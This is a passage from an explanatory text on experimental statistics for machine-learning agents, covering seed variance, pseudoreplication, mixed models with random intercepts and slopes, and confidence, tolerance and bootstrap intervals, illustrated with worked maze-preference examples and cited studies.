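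*Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) shows how much the count of independent observations can matter. The study compared two settings of a rule for choosing which checkpoint of an image classifier to keep. It used nine combinations of dataset and difficulty, five seeds for each combination, and two ways of picking a checkpoint from each run, which made 90 paired comparisons. If all 90 were independent, the difference between the settings would be statistically significant (p = 0.034 after correction for multiple tests). But two picks from the same run are not independent, so there were at most 45 independent runs.

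Ahmadian went further and made each combination of dataset and difficulty the unit, arguing that this is the finest unit the paired design supports. The original plan included eight such combinations, and with these as the units, the p-value for one of the two scoring rules was 0.50. The average difference hardly changed, staying at about 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ahmadian cautions that even eight overstates the number of independent observations, because the combinations come from just two datasets, and that eight units may be too few to detect a real effect.

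### Agents fine-tuned from one parent

Developers often pretrain one model and fine-tune it several times with different seeds. The fine-tuned models are independent draws for a claim about fine-tuning this particular parent. For a claim about the whole procedure, including pretraining, they share whatever is peculiar to the parent. The variance of a mean then has another term. With q parents, r fine-tuned models from each and m episodes per model, it is

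P/q + F/(q × r) + W/(q × r × m),

where P is the variance between parents and F is the variance between fine-tuning runs of the same parent. If there is only one parent, P stays in full no matter how many models the researchers fine-tune.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery* found that P is much larger than F. It pretrained parent networks from 43 randomly chosen seeds and fine-tuned each with 10 seeds, for 430 runs. The standard deviation of the final score was 0.036 between parents and 0.021 between fine-tuning runs of the same parent, and the intraclass correlation was 0.736. With ten runs per parent, the design effect is about 7.6, so the 430 runs carry about as much information as 56 runs with separate parents, and ten runs from a single parent carry about as much as 1.3.

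An earlier estimate from the same work gave an intraclass correlation of 0.899, but it used seven parents selected to cover the full range from bad to good. This selection makes parents look more different than they usually are, so the random sample gives a better estimate.

*Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021) gives a counterexample that shows how badly shared parents can mislead. In it, pretraining a small model has a 0.1 probability of producing a parent whose fine-tuned descendants always answer a certain question correctly. Otherwise, the descendants never do. Pretraining a larger model always produces a parent whose descendants answer correctly 20% of the time, so the larger model is better on average, at 20% against 10%. If a researcher pretrains two parents of each size and fine-tunes each one infinitely many times, then in one experiment in a hundred,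 both small parents will have descendants that always answer correctly, and the small model will appear to be better by 80 percentage points.

The researchers thought such a case unlikely in practice, because pretraining variance is usually small and they had several parents of each size. The 43-parent experiment suggests that pretraining variance isn't always small.

Mendi and Bent's three runs all started from the same pretrained checkpoint. Their results therefore apply to reinforcement learning on that model, and the variation they found does not include any that starting from different checkpoints would have added.

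### Agents that share levels

Agents trained on the same pool of levels are independent samples of what training on that pool produces. If most mazes in the pool happen to have the goal object near the top right corner, a hundred agents might all learn to go there. Their agreement would be a real finding about this pool, but a different pool might produce agents that do something else. A claim about mazes of this type therefore needs several pools, and the pool becomes another source of variance, with seeds nested within it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek let the seed choose the training levels, so the differences between their agents already include this variation.

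Shared test levels cause a similar problem. The formula B/k + W/(k × m) assumes that each agent plays its own random levels. In practice, researchers usually test every agent on the same ones, and a panel that happens to be easy raises every agent's score. Reveron-Fonseca tested all agents on the same 64 maps and used a formula with separate terms for seeds and maps. The variance of a mean score over S seeds, M maps and R evaluations per map is

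seed/S + (seed × map)/(S × M) + noise/(S × M × R) + map/M,

where each word stands for a variance. "Map" is how much maps differ in difficulty for all agents, "seed × map" is how much particular agents find particular maps easier than other agents do, and "noise" is how much the outcome varies when the same agent plays the same map again.

The last term doesn't contain S, so more training runs can't reduce it. For the agent without memory, the variance between maps was 0.091, compared with 0.003 between seeds. With 64 maps, this term alone gives a 95% interval of more than ±7 points. Estimating this agent's success on new maps to within 5 points would therefore take more maps, however many seeds Reveron-Fonseca trained.

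The last term disappears if the claim is only about those 64 maps. Knopov and Shvai prove the equivalent result for any shared test set, showing that once the set is fixed, the runs are independent and the usual calculation from one score per run is valid for a claim about performance on that set. The term also cancels when two conditions are compared on the same maps, provided each map is equally hard in both conditions.

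### One seed number in two procedures

Researchers often train procedure A with seeds 1 to 5 and procedure B with the same five seeds. That makes ten training runs, five per procedure. Reusing the seeds doesn't merge the two runs labeled "seed 3" into one, and it doesn't add evidence about either procedure. *Conditioned Direct Feedback Alignment via Activity and Error Geometry* (2026) similarly notes that reusing seeds across networks of different widths doesn't make the widths independent replicates.

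Giving two runs the same seed makes their comparison more precise only if it makes the runs alike, because the difference between similar runs varies less than the difference between unrelated ones. A random-number generator produces the same sequence from the same seed, but two programs may use up that sequence at different rates. Krishnamachari warns that the programs then soon face different random events, and recommends generating the shared events once, such as the order of the training levels, and replaying them for both.

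Reveron-Fonseca's experiment provides a rough test of whether sharing a seed makes runs more alike. The two agents, one with memory and one without, trained on the same 30 seeds. Their scores had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points across seeds, so the difference between two unrelated runs would have a standard deviation of about 12 points. The published interval for the paired difference, 20.8 to 29.5 points, also implies a standard deviation of about 12, so sharing the seed seems to have made the runs no more alike. It did no harm either, because the analysis counted 30 differences rather than 60 runs.

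When one agent is tested under two conditions, both preference rates come from the same weights, so the rates are paired.

### Deterministic agents on fixed levels

Some agents produce no episode noise. If an agent always takes its most probable action, and the game is deterministic and the levels are fixed, then the agent will play each level the same way every time. Its preference rate on those levels is then exact, so one might object that the comparison doesn't need standard errors.

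If a claim is only about what this agent does on these 1,000 levels, a researcher can play each level once and report the result without an interval, because playing them again would add no information.

The objection barely affects the claim about the procedure. Removing the episode noise from the example removes W/(k × m), which lowers the standard error only from 0.135 to 0.134. The objection strengthens the case for counting agents as the independent observations, because differences between the five agents are now the only source of variation.

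The objection doesn't apply to training, even though Reveron-Fonseca can rerun a seed and get identical weights, because the variation comes from the choice of seeds. Rerunning a seed doesn't produce a second agent. An experimenter who used seeds 1 to 5 could as easily have used 6 to 10, and a claim about the procedure has to hold for those too.

Experimenters can also make an agent look deterministic by fixing the random numbers it uses to choose its actions. Reveron-Fonseca did this in the main evaluation, so testing the same weights twice gave the same result, but that result was only one sample of how the agent could behave. When the saved agents replayed their levels with new random numbers, the conclusion about whether an agent with memory had learned the task changed for 8 of the 30 seeds.

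## Treating seeds as a random factor

The formula B/k + W/(k × m) gives the variance of an average preference rate in one test condition. Comparing two conditions adds another source of variation, because agents from different seeds may respond differently to the same change. In the rebuilt maze, some agents switched to the line when its color changed from red to green, while others kept going to the gem. Statisticians handle this variation with a mixed model, which has both fixed and random factors.

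### Fixed and random factors

A factor is anything that differs between observations, such as the line's color or the training seed. It is fixed if the claim is only about the values used in the experiment. A researcher who compares a red line with a green one wants to know about those two colors, so anyone repeating the experiment would use them again. A factor is random if its values stand for a larger population that the claim covers. Seeds 1 to 10 stand for all the seeds the researcher might have drawn, so a colleague could use seeds 11 to 20 without changing the question.

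Seeds are a random factor when the claim is about the training procedure, but they can be fixed for other purposes. If a company has trained ten agents and will only ever use those ten, seeds are fixed for claims about those agents, and the uncertainty comes from episodes alone.

Psychologists have argued about this distinction for decades, because they draw conclusions about people in general from a few dozen participants. Much of the advice on mixed models comes from their field, especially from *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013). In its running example, a company feeds two recipes to seven cats for a month. Some cats eat more of everything, and some like one recipe better than the other. Agents trained with different seeds can also differ in both ways.

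### The model term by term

Let y(s, c, i) be the outcome of episode i for the agent from seed s in condition c. The mixed model is

y(s, c, i) = μ + β x(c) + a(s) + b(s) x(c) + e(s, c, i),

where x(c) is 0 in the reference condition, say a red line, and 1 in the changed condition, a green line.

| Term | Meaning | Value for one invented agent |
|---|---|---|
| μ | Baseline: the average preference rate of the procedure's agents in the reference condition | 0.60 |
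| β | Condition effect: how much that average changes in the other condition | +0.10 |
| a(s) | The seed's own baseline: how far this agent's rate is from μ in the reference condition | +0.15 |
| b(s) | The seed's own response: how far this agent's change is from β | −0.30 |
| e(s, c, i) | Episode noise | Differs in every episode |

This agent's true rate is 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75 with the red line and 0.60 + 0.10 + 0.15 − 0.30 = 0.55 with the green line. It goes to the gem less often when the line turns green, unlike the average agent, which goes to it more often.

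Statisticians call a(s) a random intercept and b(s) a random slope. Both average to zero over all possible seeds, and the analysis estimates how widely each varies. They can be correlated. An agent that already goes to the gem in 95% of its episodes can't rise by another 10 points, so a high a(s) will often come with a low b(s).

### Testing every agent in both conditions

Suppose each agent plays m episodes in each condition. With ē for an agent's average noise in a condition, its condition difference is

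d(s) = [μ + β + a(s) + b(s) + ē(s, 1)] − [μ + a(s) + ē(s, 0)] = β + b(s) + ē(s, 1) − ē(s, 0).

The agent's baseline a(s) appears in both brackets, so it cancels. If ten agents had played only the red condition and ten others only the green one, the baselines would not cancel, and their variance would add to the standard error. The seed's response b(s) remains because it appears in only one bracket. It is a property of the trained weights, so running more episodes with the same agent will not average it away.

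Let D be the variance of b(s) and W the variance of the episode noise. The average difference over k agents then has the variance

D/k + 2W/(k × m).

An example experiment has 10 seeds, 100 episodes per condition, a standard deviation of 0.30 across the seeds' responses (so D = 0.09), an episode variance of 0.12 and an observed average difference of 0.10.

| | With b(s) in the model | Without b(s) |
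|---|---|---|
| Variance from the seeds' responses | 0.009 | 0 |
| Variance from episode noise | 0.00024 | 0.00024 |
| Standard error | 0.096 | 0.0155 |
| Difference divided by standard error | 1.04 | 6.5 |
| 95% interval for the difference | −12 to +32 points | +7 to +13 points |
| p-value | about 0.3 | about one in ten billion |

The data are the same in both columns. With b(s), they are compatible with no effect, or with an effect in the opposite direction. Without it, they look decisive. (Software that fitted the smaller model to real data would give a standard error nearer to 0.017, because part of the variation between seeds would end up in its estimate of the noise. That hardly helps.)

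If the true effect were zero, the smaller model would also give a false positive in about 75% of experiments, instead of the nominal 5%. This is because the observed average varies with a standard error of 0.096, but the smaller model counts anything beyond ±0.03 as significant. With 1,000 episodes per condition instead of 100, the false positive rate rises to about 92%.

Barr and colleagues say that models with only random intercepts can have "catastrophically high" false-positive rates, and they attribute the problem to a common belief that intercepts are enough. Ignoring a(s) makes real effects harder to detect because differences between agents' baselines count as noise. Ignoring b(s) is more dangerous because variation in agents' responses to the condition can itself produce a difference between the condition averages. Barr and colleagues' rule is to include a unit's own response to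 a condition whenever the unit provides more than one observation in each condition, as agents tested for many episodes always do.

### One difference per seed

An experimenter can get the right standard error without fitting a mixed model. Suppose the ten agents' condition differences, in percentage points, are 54, 48, 36, 22, 15, 5, −8, −15, −22 and −35. Their mean is 10 and their standard deviation is 30.3, so the standard error is 30.3/√10, or 9.6 points. A one-sample t-test divides the mean by this standard error and gets 1.04, but with ten agents the result needs to exceed 2.26 to be significant at the 5% level. The list also shows that four of the ten agents changed in the opposite direction to the average.

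The mixed model gives the same answer as the t-test above when there are two conditions, every agent plays the same number of episodes in each, and the model treats effects as additive on the scale of the rates. Barr and colleagues explain the equivalence using analysis of variance, which psychologists used before mixed models. It divides the variation between conditions by the variation in how subjects respond to the conditions, and this ratio is the square of the t value above.

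The mixed model and the t-test can give different results when agents play unequal numbers of episodes. If some agents played 500 episodes and others 20, the mixed model gives more weight to the agents whose rates are estimated more precisely, whereas the t-test weights all agents equally. The results also differ when the agents' differences between conditions happen to vary less than expected from episode noise alone. Mixed-model software then estimates D as zero and calculates the standard error from the noise, while the t-test still uses the observed spread of the differences.

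Designs with two factors need more care. Suppose a researcher trains ten agents with procedure A and ten with procedure B, tests all twenty with a red and a green line, and asks whether color affects A's agents more. According to Barr and colleagues' guideline, the interaction between two factors needs a unit-specific term only if every unit goes through all combinations of them. Here no agent does, because each is trained with only one procedure. Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, later called the guideline technically correct but inadequate. Someone who followed it literally might leave out all seed-specific responses, even though the agents still differ in how they respond to the line's color. The researcher can avoid this mistake by calculating one difference, d(s), for each agent and comparing A's ten values with B's ten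 in a two-sample t-test.

### Yes-or-no outcomes

The model above adds up effects as if a preference rate could take any value. An agent that starts at 95% and gains 10 points would end at 105%. The logistic version avoids this by adding up effects on the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = μ + β x(c) + a(s) + b(s) x(c),

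where p is the probability that this agent reaches the gem first in this condition. The equation has no separate noise term, because the chance in each episode is already in p. An increase of 1 in the log-odds takes an agent from 50% to 73%, but takes another from 95% to only 98%. *Strong Expectations Cancel Locality Effects*, a study of how people read Hindi sentences, used this kind of model for participants' right or wrong answers to questions.

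The logistic model and the test on one difference per seed usually lead to the same conclusion when most agents have rates between about 20% and 80% and play equally many episodes, because log-odds are nearly linear in the rate over that range. They can disagree when some agents have rates near 0% or 100%. Suppose half of the agents go from 50% to 40%, and the other half go from 95% to 99%. The average rate falls by 3 points, but the average log-odds rise by 0.62. Both figures are correct, so the experimenter has to decide beforehand which one the claim is about. A claim about the average preference rate needs the difference in rates.

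The logistic model also assumes that a(s) follows a normal distribution across seeds, which may not hold for trained agents. An agent that goes to the gem in all 100 episodes has infinite log-odds if estimated alone, and the model uses this assumption to give it a finite value. The assumption fits poorly when a training procedure produces agents that either always go to the gem or always go to the line. The t-test on differences makes a weaker assumption, that the average difference across agents is roughly normal, and this becomes safer as the number of agents grows.

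### Levels as a second random factor

Test levels are usually a sample too. If an experimenter draws 100 mazes from a generator and makes a claim about mazes of that type, the levels are a random factor alongside the seeds. The two factors are crossed if every agent plays every level, and levels are nested within seeds if each agent has its own set. For level j, the model gains a term g(j), which represents how much the maze favors the gem for all agents, and a term h(j)x(c), which represents how much the maze changes the effect of the line's color.

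If both conditions use the same mazes and only the color differs, g(j) cancels like an agent's baseline, and h(j) remains. With one episode per agent, maze and condition over L mazes, the variance of the average difference is

D/k + H/L + 2W/(k × L),

where H is the variance of h(j). Suppose the mazes' responses have a standard deviation of 0.20, so that H = 0.04, and the other numbers are as before. With 100 mazes, the standard error grows only from 0.096 to 0.098. If the experimenter had made ten mazes by hand and had each agent play each of them ten times per condition, the standard error would be 0.115. Game generators make levels almost free, so this term is rarely the main problem in Procgen-style tests. It matters more when a researcher writes a small number of test scenarios by hand.

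The psychologist Herbert Clark made the argument about language in 1973, in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. Experimenters treated their participants as a sample but treated the words they tested as if no others existed. According to Barr and colleagues, Clark's paper pushed the field to show that results also hold for other words. Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, a test that allowed for variation among participants or among words, but not both, produced false positives at least ten times as often as intended.

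Psychologists then often ran two tests, one across participants and one across words, and accepted a result if both were significant. Barr and colleagues point out that this doesn't fix the problem. A significant result across participants could come from differences between the words, and one across words could come from participants who respond differently to the treatment, so both tests can be significant when the average effect is zero. An analysis of agents that tests once across seeds and once across levels has the same flaw, and needs one model with both factors instead.

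Careful design reduces the problem. In a set of seminar slides, Schuurman (2011) summarizes a counterargument to Clark, that the test across participants is enough if experimenters match or counterbalance their words between conditions. Using the same mazes in both conditions is a close match of this kind, but it removes only g(j). Some experiments can't reuse items this way. In another of Barr and colleagues' examples, people decide as quickly as possible whether a string of letters is an English word, and the experimenter compares response times for two types of word. The same words can't appear in both conditions because no word belongs to both types.

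### Too few seeds to estimate a variance

Training only five agents gives a poor estimate of D. If the five differences have a standard deviation of 0.30, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.18 to 0.86. In about one experiment in four, the estimated variance will be less than half the true variance.

However, leaving b(s) out also amounts to estimating D, as zero, which is a bad estimate when agents are known to disagree. The t-test accounts for the uncertainty in the estimated variance by raising the threshold for significance. With five seeds, the average difference has to exceed 2.78 standard errors, compared with 1.96 when the variance is known. Using 1.96 anyway would give a false positive in about 12% of experiments. The correction is exact only if the differences are normally distributed across seeds, and five seeds are too few to check that.

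Many tests in mixed-model software are approximations for large samples, so analysts with few seeds should use a small-sample correction. The estimate of D can also be zero by chance. In the worked example with five seeds and only 10 episodes per condition, this would happen about 7% of the time, and the software would then compute the standard error as if all agents responded alike. With 100 episodes per condition, it would almost never happen.

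Researchers disagree about how many random terms to include. Barr and colleagues recommend the maximal model, which includes every term that the design allows. Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Parsimonious Mixed Models*, and Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, question that advice. *How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes*, which applies mixed models to eye movements, summarizes their objections. Maximal models can lose much of their power when some of the variances are very small, and the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of random terms. An experiment with four test conditions has four seed-specific terms, which have four variances and six correlations. Five agents are too few to estimate all ten parameters.

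There is a strong case for including b(s) when comparing two conditions. If the seeds' responses do not vary, including it with ten seeds raises the threshold for significance from about 1.96 to 2.26 standard errors. In the worked example, where they did vary, leaving it out gave false positives in three experiments out of four. Testing whether to include b(s) has little power with few seeds, so it will often lead an experimenter to drop a term that belongs in the model. If the software fails to fit the full model, Barr and colleagues suggest removing the correlation between a(s) and b(s) before considering whether to remove b(s). With more than two conditions, an experimenter can choose the one or two comparisons that matter and calculate one difference per seed for each.

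### Mixed models in machine learning

Some machine-learning researchers have adopted mixed models, but their versions often omit the term that matters most for comparing test conditions. Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, compare language systems by fitting one model that includes a difference between the systems and one that doesn't, then checking how much better the first explains the scores. Their model has a random intercept for each test sentence, which accounts for some sentences being harder than others and makes the comparison more sensitive.

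The model has no term for the training run. Hagmann and colleagues argue that grouping scores by sentence accounts for any uncertainty from training, but a good run raises scores on all sentences together, and the model treats these shared increases as independent noise. In their text-summarization example, the older system scored 21.13 on a measure of overlapping word pairs and the newer one 21.17, with a p-value below 0.0001. That result is evidence about how the two systems would compare on other texts, but it doesn't establish that the next pair of training runs would rank them in the same order. Clark's psychologists made the opposite mistake, accounting for differences between learners but not between test items.

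*DECoVaC* (Boquet, Delisle and colleagues, 2019) treats the seed as a random factor. The study ran three image classifiers with two optimizers, ten seeds, 15 random settings of the training hyperparameters (such as the learning rate) for each seed, and ten reruns of every combination, for a total of 9,000 runs. The statistical model has random intercepts for seed and for hyperparameter setting, and the tests use small-sample corrections. The standard deviation of accuracy was 4.2 percentage points between hyperparameter settings, 0.6 between seeds and 2.1 for everything else.

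The 0.6 points are a poor guide to how much retraining with a new seed would change any one classifier. The same ten seed numbers were used for all the classifiers and optimizers, and a random intercept for the seed number measures only the effect a number has on all of them alike. There is no reason to expect seed 3 to be lucky for three different programs. If it helps one classifier and hurts another, that variation goes into the residual, because the model has no term for how each classifier responds to a particular seed.

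Geburek, Mallik and colleagues (2024), in *LMEMs for post-hoc analysis of HPO Benchmarking*, analyze experiments on automatic hyperparameter search with 50 seeds, and treat the benchmark problem as a random factor. They first check whether the seed explains any algorithm's performance and find that it does not. The check is a sensible way to catch faulty data, but passing it doesn't mean that runs with different seeds gave similar results. Geburek and colleagues caution that inexperienced users can easily misuse flexible formulas, and that a simple analysis of variance may be preferable when in doubt. For two conditions and one set of agents, that simple analysis amounts to testing one difference per seed.

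### Many training pipelines, one seed each

Some experiments vary the training and use a single seed for each version. Brown and Young (2026) did this with 298 agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the agents in 8 by 8 mazes to reach an object with a particular shape and color, such as a red cross. Some agents had one stage of training, and others had a second stage with a different goal object. Each sequence of stages is a training pipeline. Some mazes also contained a distractor, an object with no effect on the reward.

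They then placed two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. Four colors and six shapes gave 24 objects and 276 pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with each pair, for 27,600 episodes per agent and more than 8 million in total.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent using three quarters of the pairs, and the scores predicted which object the agent would favor in the remaining pairs about 90% of the time. Shape usually influenced choices more than color. Agents trained in two stages kept some preference for features of their first goal. When the two goals shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature.

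Brown and Young acknowledge that they trained each agent with a single seed, but say that their many pipeline variations provide "symmetries that serve a similar role". Whether this is true depends on the claim being tested. In the mixed model, an agent's score is the sum of its pipeline's effect and its seed's deviation, and the two cannot be separated with only one agent per pipeline.

Seed effects don't need to be separated out when averaging over many separately trained agents. They average out, and the spread between agents already includes them, so a standard error calculated across agents accounts for seed variance. Brown and Young calculate theirs this way and avoid the error of counting 8 million episodes as independent. Some of their averages cover few agents, however. Their first ranking of the features uses the 12 agents with one stage of training and no distractor, and only three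 of those trained on a cross.

A claim about a single training pipeline is vulnerable to seed variance when it is based on one agent. Brown and Young describe an agent trained on a red cross that strongly preferred crosses to red objects, and one trained on a red diamond that strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. The shapes may have caused this contrast, but there was only one agent of each kind, and in the rebuilt maze with a green line, agents trained by the same procedure differed about as much as these two.

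True symmetries would help more than variety alone. Brown and Young left out blue goals in the second stage because red and blue each occupy one color channel, which makes training on blue a mirror image of training on red. By this reasoning, if the two colors are swapped in its test results, an agent trained on a blue cross is nearly a second seed for the red-cross pipeline. Their fitted model supports the symmetry on average, since its measure of how strongly a feature drives behavior is 4.5 for red and 4.8 for blue. The other features have no such mirror image, and their values are 8.9 for crosses, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black, which is also the color of the walls.

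Many of the agents are also not independent. Brown and Young produced the 96 agents with two stages and no distractors by copying each of the 12 single-stage agents eight times and training each copy further on one of eight new goals. Eight agents can therefore share a peculiarity of the same parent. If half of the variance between the 96 agents comes from their parents, they provide about as much information as 21 independent agents. This matters most for the finding that early preferences persist, because an agent's early preferences come from its parent, so the standard errors across agents are probably too small for that finding.

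The best evidence in Brown and Young's favor is that they could predict an agent's choices well from its pipeline. Their method, latent policy gradients, simulates how training changes the value of each feature, using 57 parameters shared by all agents. It correctly predicted the favored object 88% or 79% of the time, depending on how the measure treats episodes in which the agent reached neither object. If preferences had varied widely between seeds, predictions from the pipeline alone could not have come so close to the 90% achieved with an agent's own choices. Seeds therefore probably mattered less for most of the 276 pairs than they did for the green line in the rebuilt maze. But these accuracies are averages, so they would barely change if agents from different seeds disagreed on a few pairs.

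The shared parents also slightly weaken another test. Brown and Young fitted their method only to single-stage agents, and it still predicted two-stage agents' choices much better than random guessing. But the single-stage agents included the 12 parents, so any quirks the parents had could have influenced both the fit and the choices it predicted.

Training a second agent for each of the 12 single-stage pipelines without distractors would measure the seed variance directly, because the two agents in each pair would differ only in their seed. This would take 36 million more training steps, about 11% of the number Brown and Young used to train the 108 agents without distractors.

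## Interval estimates from few seeds

Once an experimenter has reduced each agent to one number, such as a preference rate or a condition difference, the data are a short list with one score per seed. Papers usually report the average of these scores with a shaded band or an error bar. Several calculations can produce the band or bar, and with three to five seeds the choice between them can change the conclusion.

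### What a shaded band can mean

The five invented agents from earlier went to the gem first in 95, 90, 90, 85 and 50% of their episodes, with a mean of 82%. These five numbers give four very different bands.

| Band | What it describes | Range for the five agents | Effect of training more seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | How far a typical agent lies from the mean | 64% to 100% | Settles at the procedure's true spread |
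| Standard error | How far the mean would typically move if someone repeated the experiment | 74% to 90% | Shrinks toward zero width |
| 95% confidence interval | Where the average of all the procedure's agents could plausibly lie | 59% to 105% | Shrinks toward zero width |
| Tolerance interval (90% of agents, 95% confidence) | Where nine in ten of the procedure's agents fall | 4% to 160% | Settles at the range of the middle 90% of agents |

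The tolerance interval, the least familiar of the four, is a range that contains a chosen share of the population, here 90% of the agents that the procedure would produce, with a chosen level of confidence. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) propose it in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* for showing how much agents differ. Their version assumes no particular distribution of scores. It sorts the agents' scores and drops a few from each end, using the binomial distribution to determine how many it can drop.

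With few agents, a distribution-free tolerance interval can't leave out any scores. Even the full range from the lowest score to the highest needs at least 46 runs to cover 90% of the procedure's agents with 95% confidence, and with five runs the confidence is 8%. The range in the table instead comes from a formula that assumes a normal distribution, and it is too wide to be useful. From five seeds, an experimenter can learn something about the procedure's average, but almost nothing about where most of its agents will score.

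Paul and Nema (2023), in *Understanding the effect of varying amounts of replay per step*, plotted confidence intervals and tolerance intervals for the same 30 training runs. Their agents learned to drive an underpowered simulated car up a hill using a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the long-term reward of each action. Both intervals narrowed when the agent relearned from stored experience more often. A narrower confidence interval indicates more uniform agents when the number of runs stays the same, but not when comparing papers that use different numbers of seeds. For example, fifty agents whose scores have four times the standard deviation of five others' scores still get a slightly narrower confidence interval.

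If a plot doesn't name its band, the reader has to guess. A band from 74% to 90% looks like good evidence that agents trained this way prefer the gem. If it shows one standard error, though, a band calculated like this contains the procedure's true average in only 63% of experiments with five seeds, and 58% with three. (A caption in Patterson and colleagues puts the figure for ten runs at 50%, but the t distribution gives 66%.)

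Researchers also have to explain in the caption what they repeated. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation*, name the quantity in each caption. Some of their plots show 95% confidence intervals across ten training runs, and others show standard deviations. One bar chart shows the standard deviation across five test trials for each combination of policy and scene. If the five trials tested the same trained policy, as the wording suggests, a small standard deviation means that the test is repeatable, but not that retraining would produce similar results.

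Plotting a separate confidence interval for each test condition can hide a consistent effect. Suppose the five agents' preference rates fall by 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 points when the line turns green. The interval in each condition is about 45 points wide, so the two overlap almost completely. The interval for the mean difference between conditions runs from 4.1 to 5.9 points, which makes it the better one to plot.

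### The t interval

For k seeds with mean score x̄, the t interval is

x̄ ± t × s/√k,

where s is the standard deviation of the scores. As in the t-test, the multiplier t is above 1.96 because s is only an estimate. For a 95% interval it is 12.7 with two seeds, 4.30 with three, 2.78 with five and 2.26 with ten.

For the five invented agents, multiplying the standard error of 8.2 points by 2.78 gives 22.6 points, so the interval is 59% to 105%. The upper end is impossible because an agent can't go to the gem in more than 100% of its episodes. This is a sign that the scores don't follow the roughly normal distribution that the formula assumes. Cutting the interval off at 100% is harmless, but it doesn't correct the lower end.

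Patterson and colleagues point out that two seeds are enough to calculate a t interval but not to judge whether the scores are roughly normal. They suggest plotting the scores to check this before relying on the interval.

Some researchers multiply the standard error by 1.96 however few seeds they have. Sun and colleagues do this with ten runs, and with five in a check on their results. If the scores are normally distributed, the resulting intervals contain the true mean in about 92% of experiments with ten seeds, and in fewer with five.

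### Resampling the seeds

The bootstrap uses the observed scores as a stand-in for the whole population of agents, so it doesn't assume the scores are normally distributed. The simplest version is the percentile bootstrap.

1. List one score for each of the k seeds.
2. Draw k scores from the list at random with replacement, so that some seeds may appear several times and others not at all.
3. Calculate the mean of the drawn scores.
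4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 10,000.
5. Sort the resulting means and report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval.

For the five invented agents, this gives 66% to 92%. Unlike the t interval, this range includes only possible values. It is also little more than half as wide, but that does not make the estimate more precise.

Part of the gap comes from the multiplier. The resampled means are roughly normally distributed, so the middle 95% of them reaches about 1.96 standard errors to either side, which doesn't account for error in the estimated spread. The bootstrap's standard error is also too small, because scores lie closer to their own mean than to the population's. The t interval corrects for this by dividing by k − 1 when calculating s. Without that correction, the bootstrap's standard error is 11% smaller with five seeds and 18% smaller with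 three.

With three seeds, a 95% percentile bootstrap interval runs from the lowest score to the highest. There are 27 equally likely ways to draw three scores in order with replacement, and one of them picks the lowest score every time. That is 3.7% of draws, more than the 2.5% that the interval leaves out at the bottom, and the same is true of the highest score at the top. If the distribution of scores is symmetric, all three seeds fall on the same side of the true mean one time in four, so the interval misses the mean 25% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

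| Seeds | Multiplier for the t interval | Approximate multiplier for the bootstrap | Experiments in which the bootstrap interval contains the true mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 1.60 | 75% |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.75 | about 84% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 1.86 | about 90% |
| 30 | 2.05 | 1.93 | about 94% |

These percentages assume normally distributed scores, for which the t interval contains the true mean in exactly 95% of experiments. Both methods do worse when the scores are skewed.

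Sun and colleagues compared a bootstrap interval for ten runs with their 1.96 interval and took the close agreement as a sign that their results are robust. But neither method accounts for error in estimating the spread from so few runs, so the two would agree even when both intervals are too narrow.

Patterson and colleagues recommend the bootstrap as the default for most comparisons because it makes few assumptions, but they note that it needs more data. That is reasonable advice for dozens of runs, but with three to five seeds the t interval is safer. An experimenter can also plot each agent as a dot, since five dots take no more room than a band.

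### Resampling seeds and then episodes

Each agent's score is itself an estimate from a limited number of episodes, and the two-stage bootstrap is meant to account for this. Each round draws k seeds with replacement, resamples episodes with replacement within each drawn seed, and recalculates that agent's rate before averaging. In a comparison of two test conditions, each drawn seed includes its episodes from both conditions, so the rates stay paired.

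The earlier example, in which one procedure produces two kinds of agent, shows how much each stage matters. Five agents played 200 episodes each, and the true standard error of their mean preference rate was 0.135.

| What the experimenter resamples | Typical standard error |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 episodes, pooled | 0.014 |
| Episodes within each of the same five agents | 0.011 |
| Seeds | 0.120 |
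| Seeds, then episodes | 0.121 |

Resampling the pooled episodes is pseudoreplication, and resampling episodes within each agent supports only a claim about these five agents. Resampling seeds and then episodes within each seed gives almost the same interval as resampling seeds alone, because the spread of the measured rates across seeds already includes episode noise.

With only ten episodes per agent, the second stage raises the standard error from 0.128 to 0.136, closer to the true value of 0.143. It gets closer only because it counts the episode noise twice, which happens to offset part of the shortfall from having few seeds. When every agent plays the same number of episodes, resampling the seeds alone is enough.

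The second stage is more useful when all agents play the same sample of levels and the claim extends to new ones. The experimenter should then draw one set of levels per round and use it for every agent, since a maze that favors the gem does so for all of them. (Benchmarks with several tasks often use another variant, the stratified bootstrap, which resamples seeds separately within each task.)

### Rare bad runs

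No interval method can account for a kind of agent that is missing from the sample. Patterson and colleagues show this with DQN agents in PuddleWorld, a simple navigation task where about 5% of the agents performed very badly. A sample of ten runs included none of these agents, so its average was too high and its spread too small. Four of the confidence intervals calculated from these runs missed the true mean, as estimated from 250 runs. At that rate, a sample of ten runs has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of including no bad agents.

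One interval, based on Bernstein's inequality, did contain the true mean, but it covered most of the possible range. The method requires only that the scores have known limits. To detect a difference between DQN and another algorithm, Patterson and colleagues needed as many as 1,000 runs with this method but only 30 with the percentile bootstrap.

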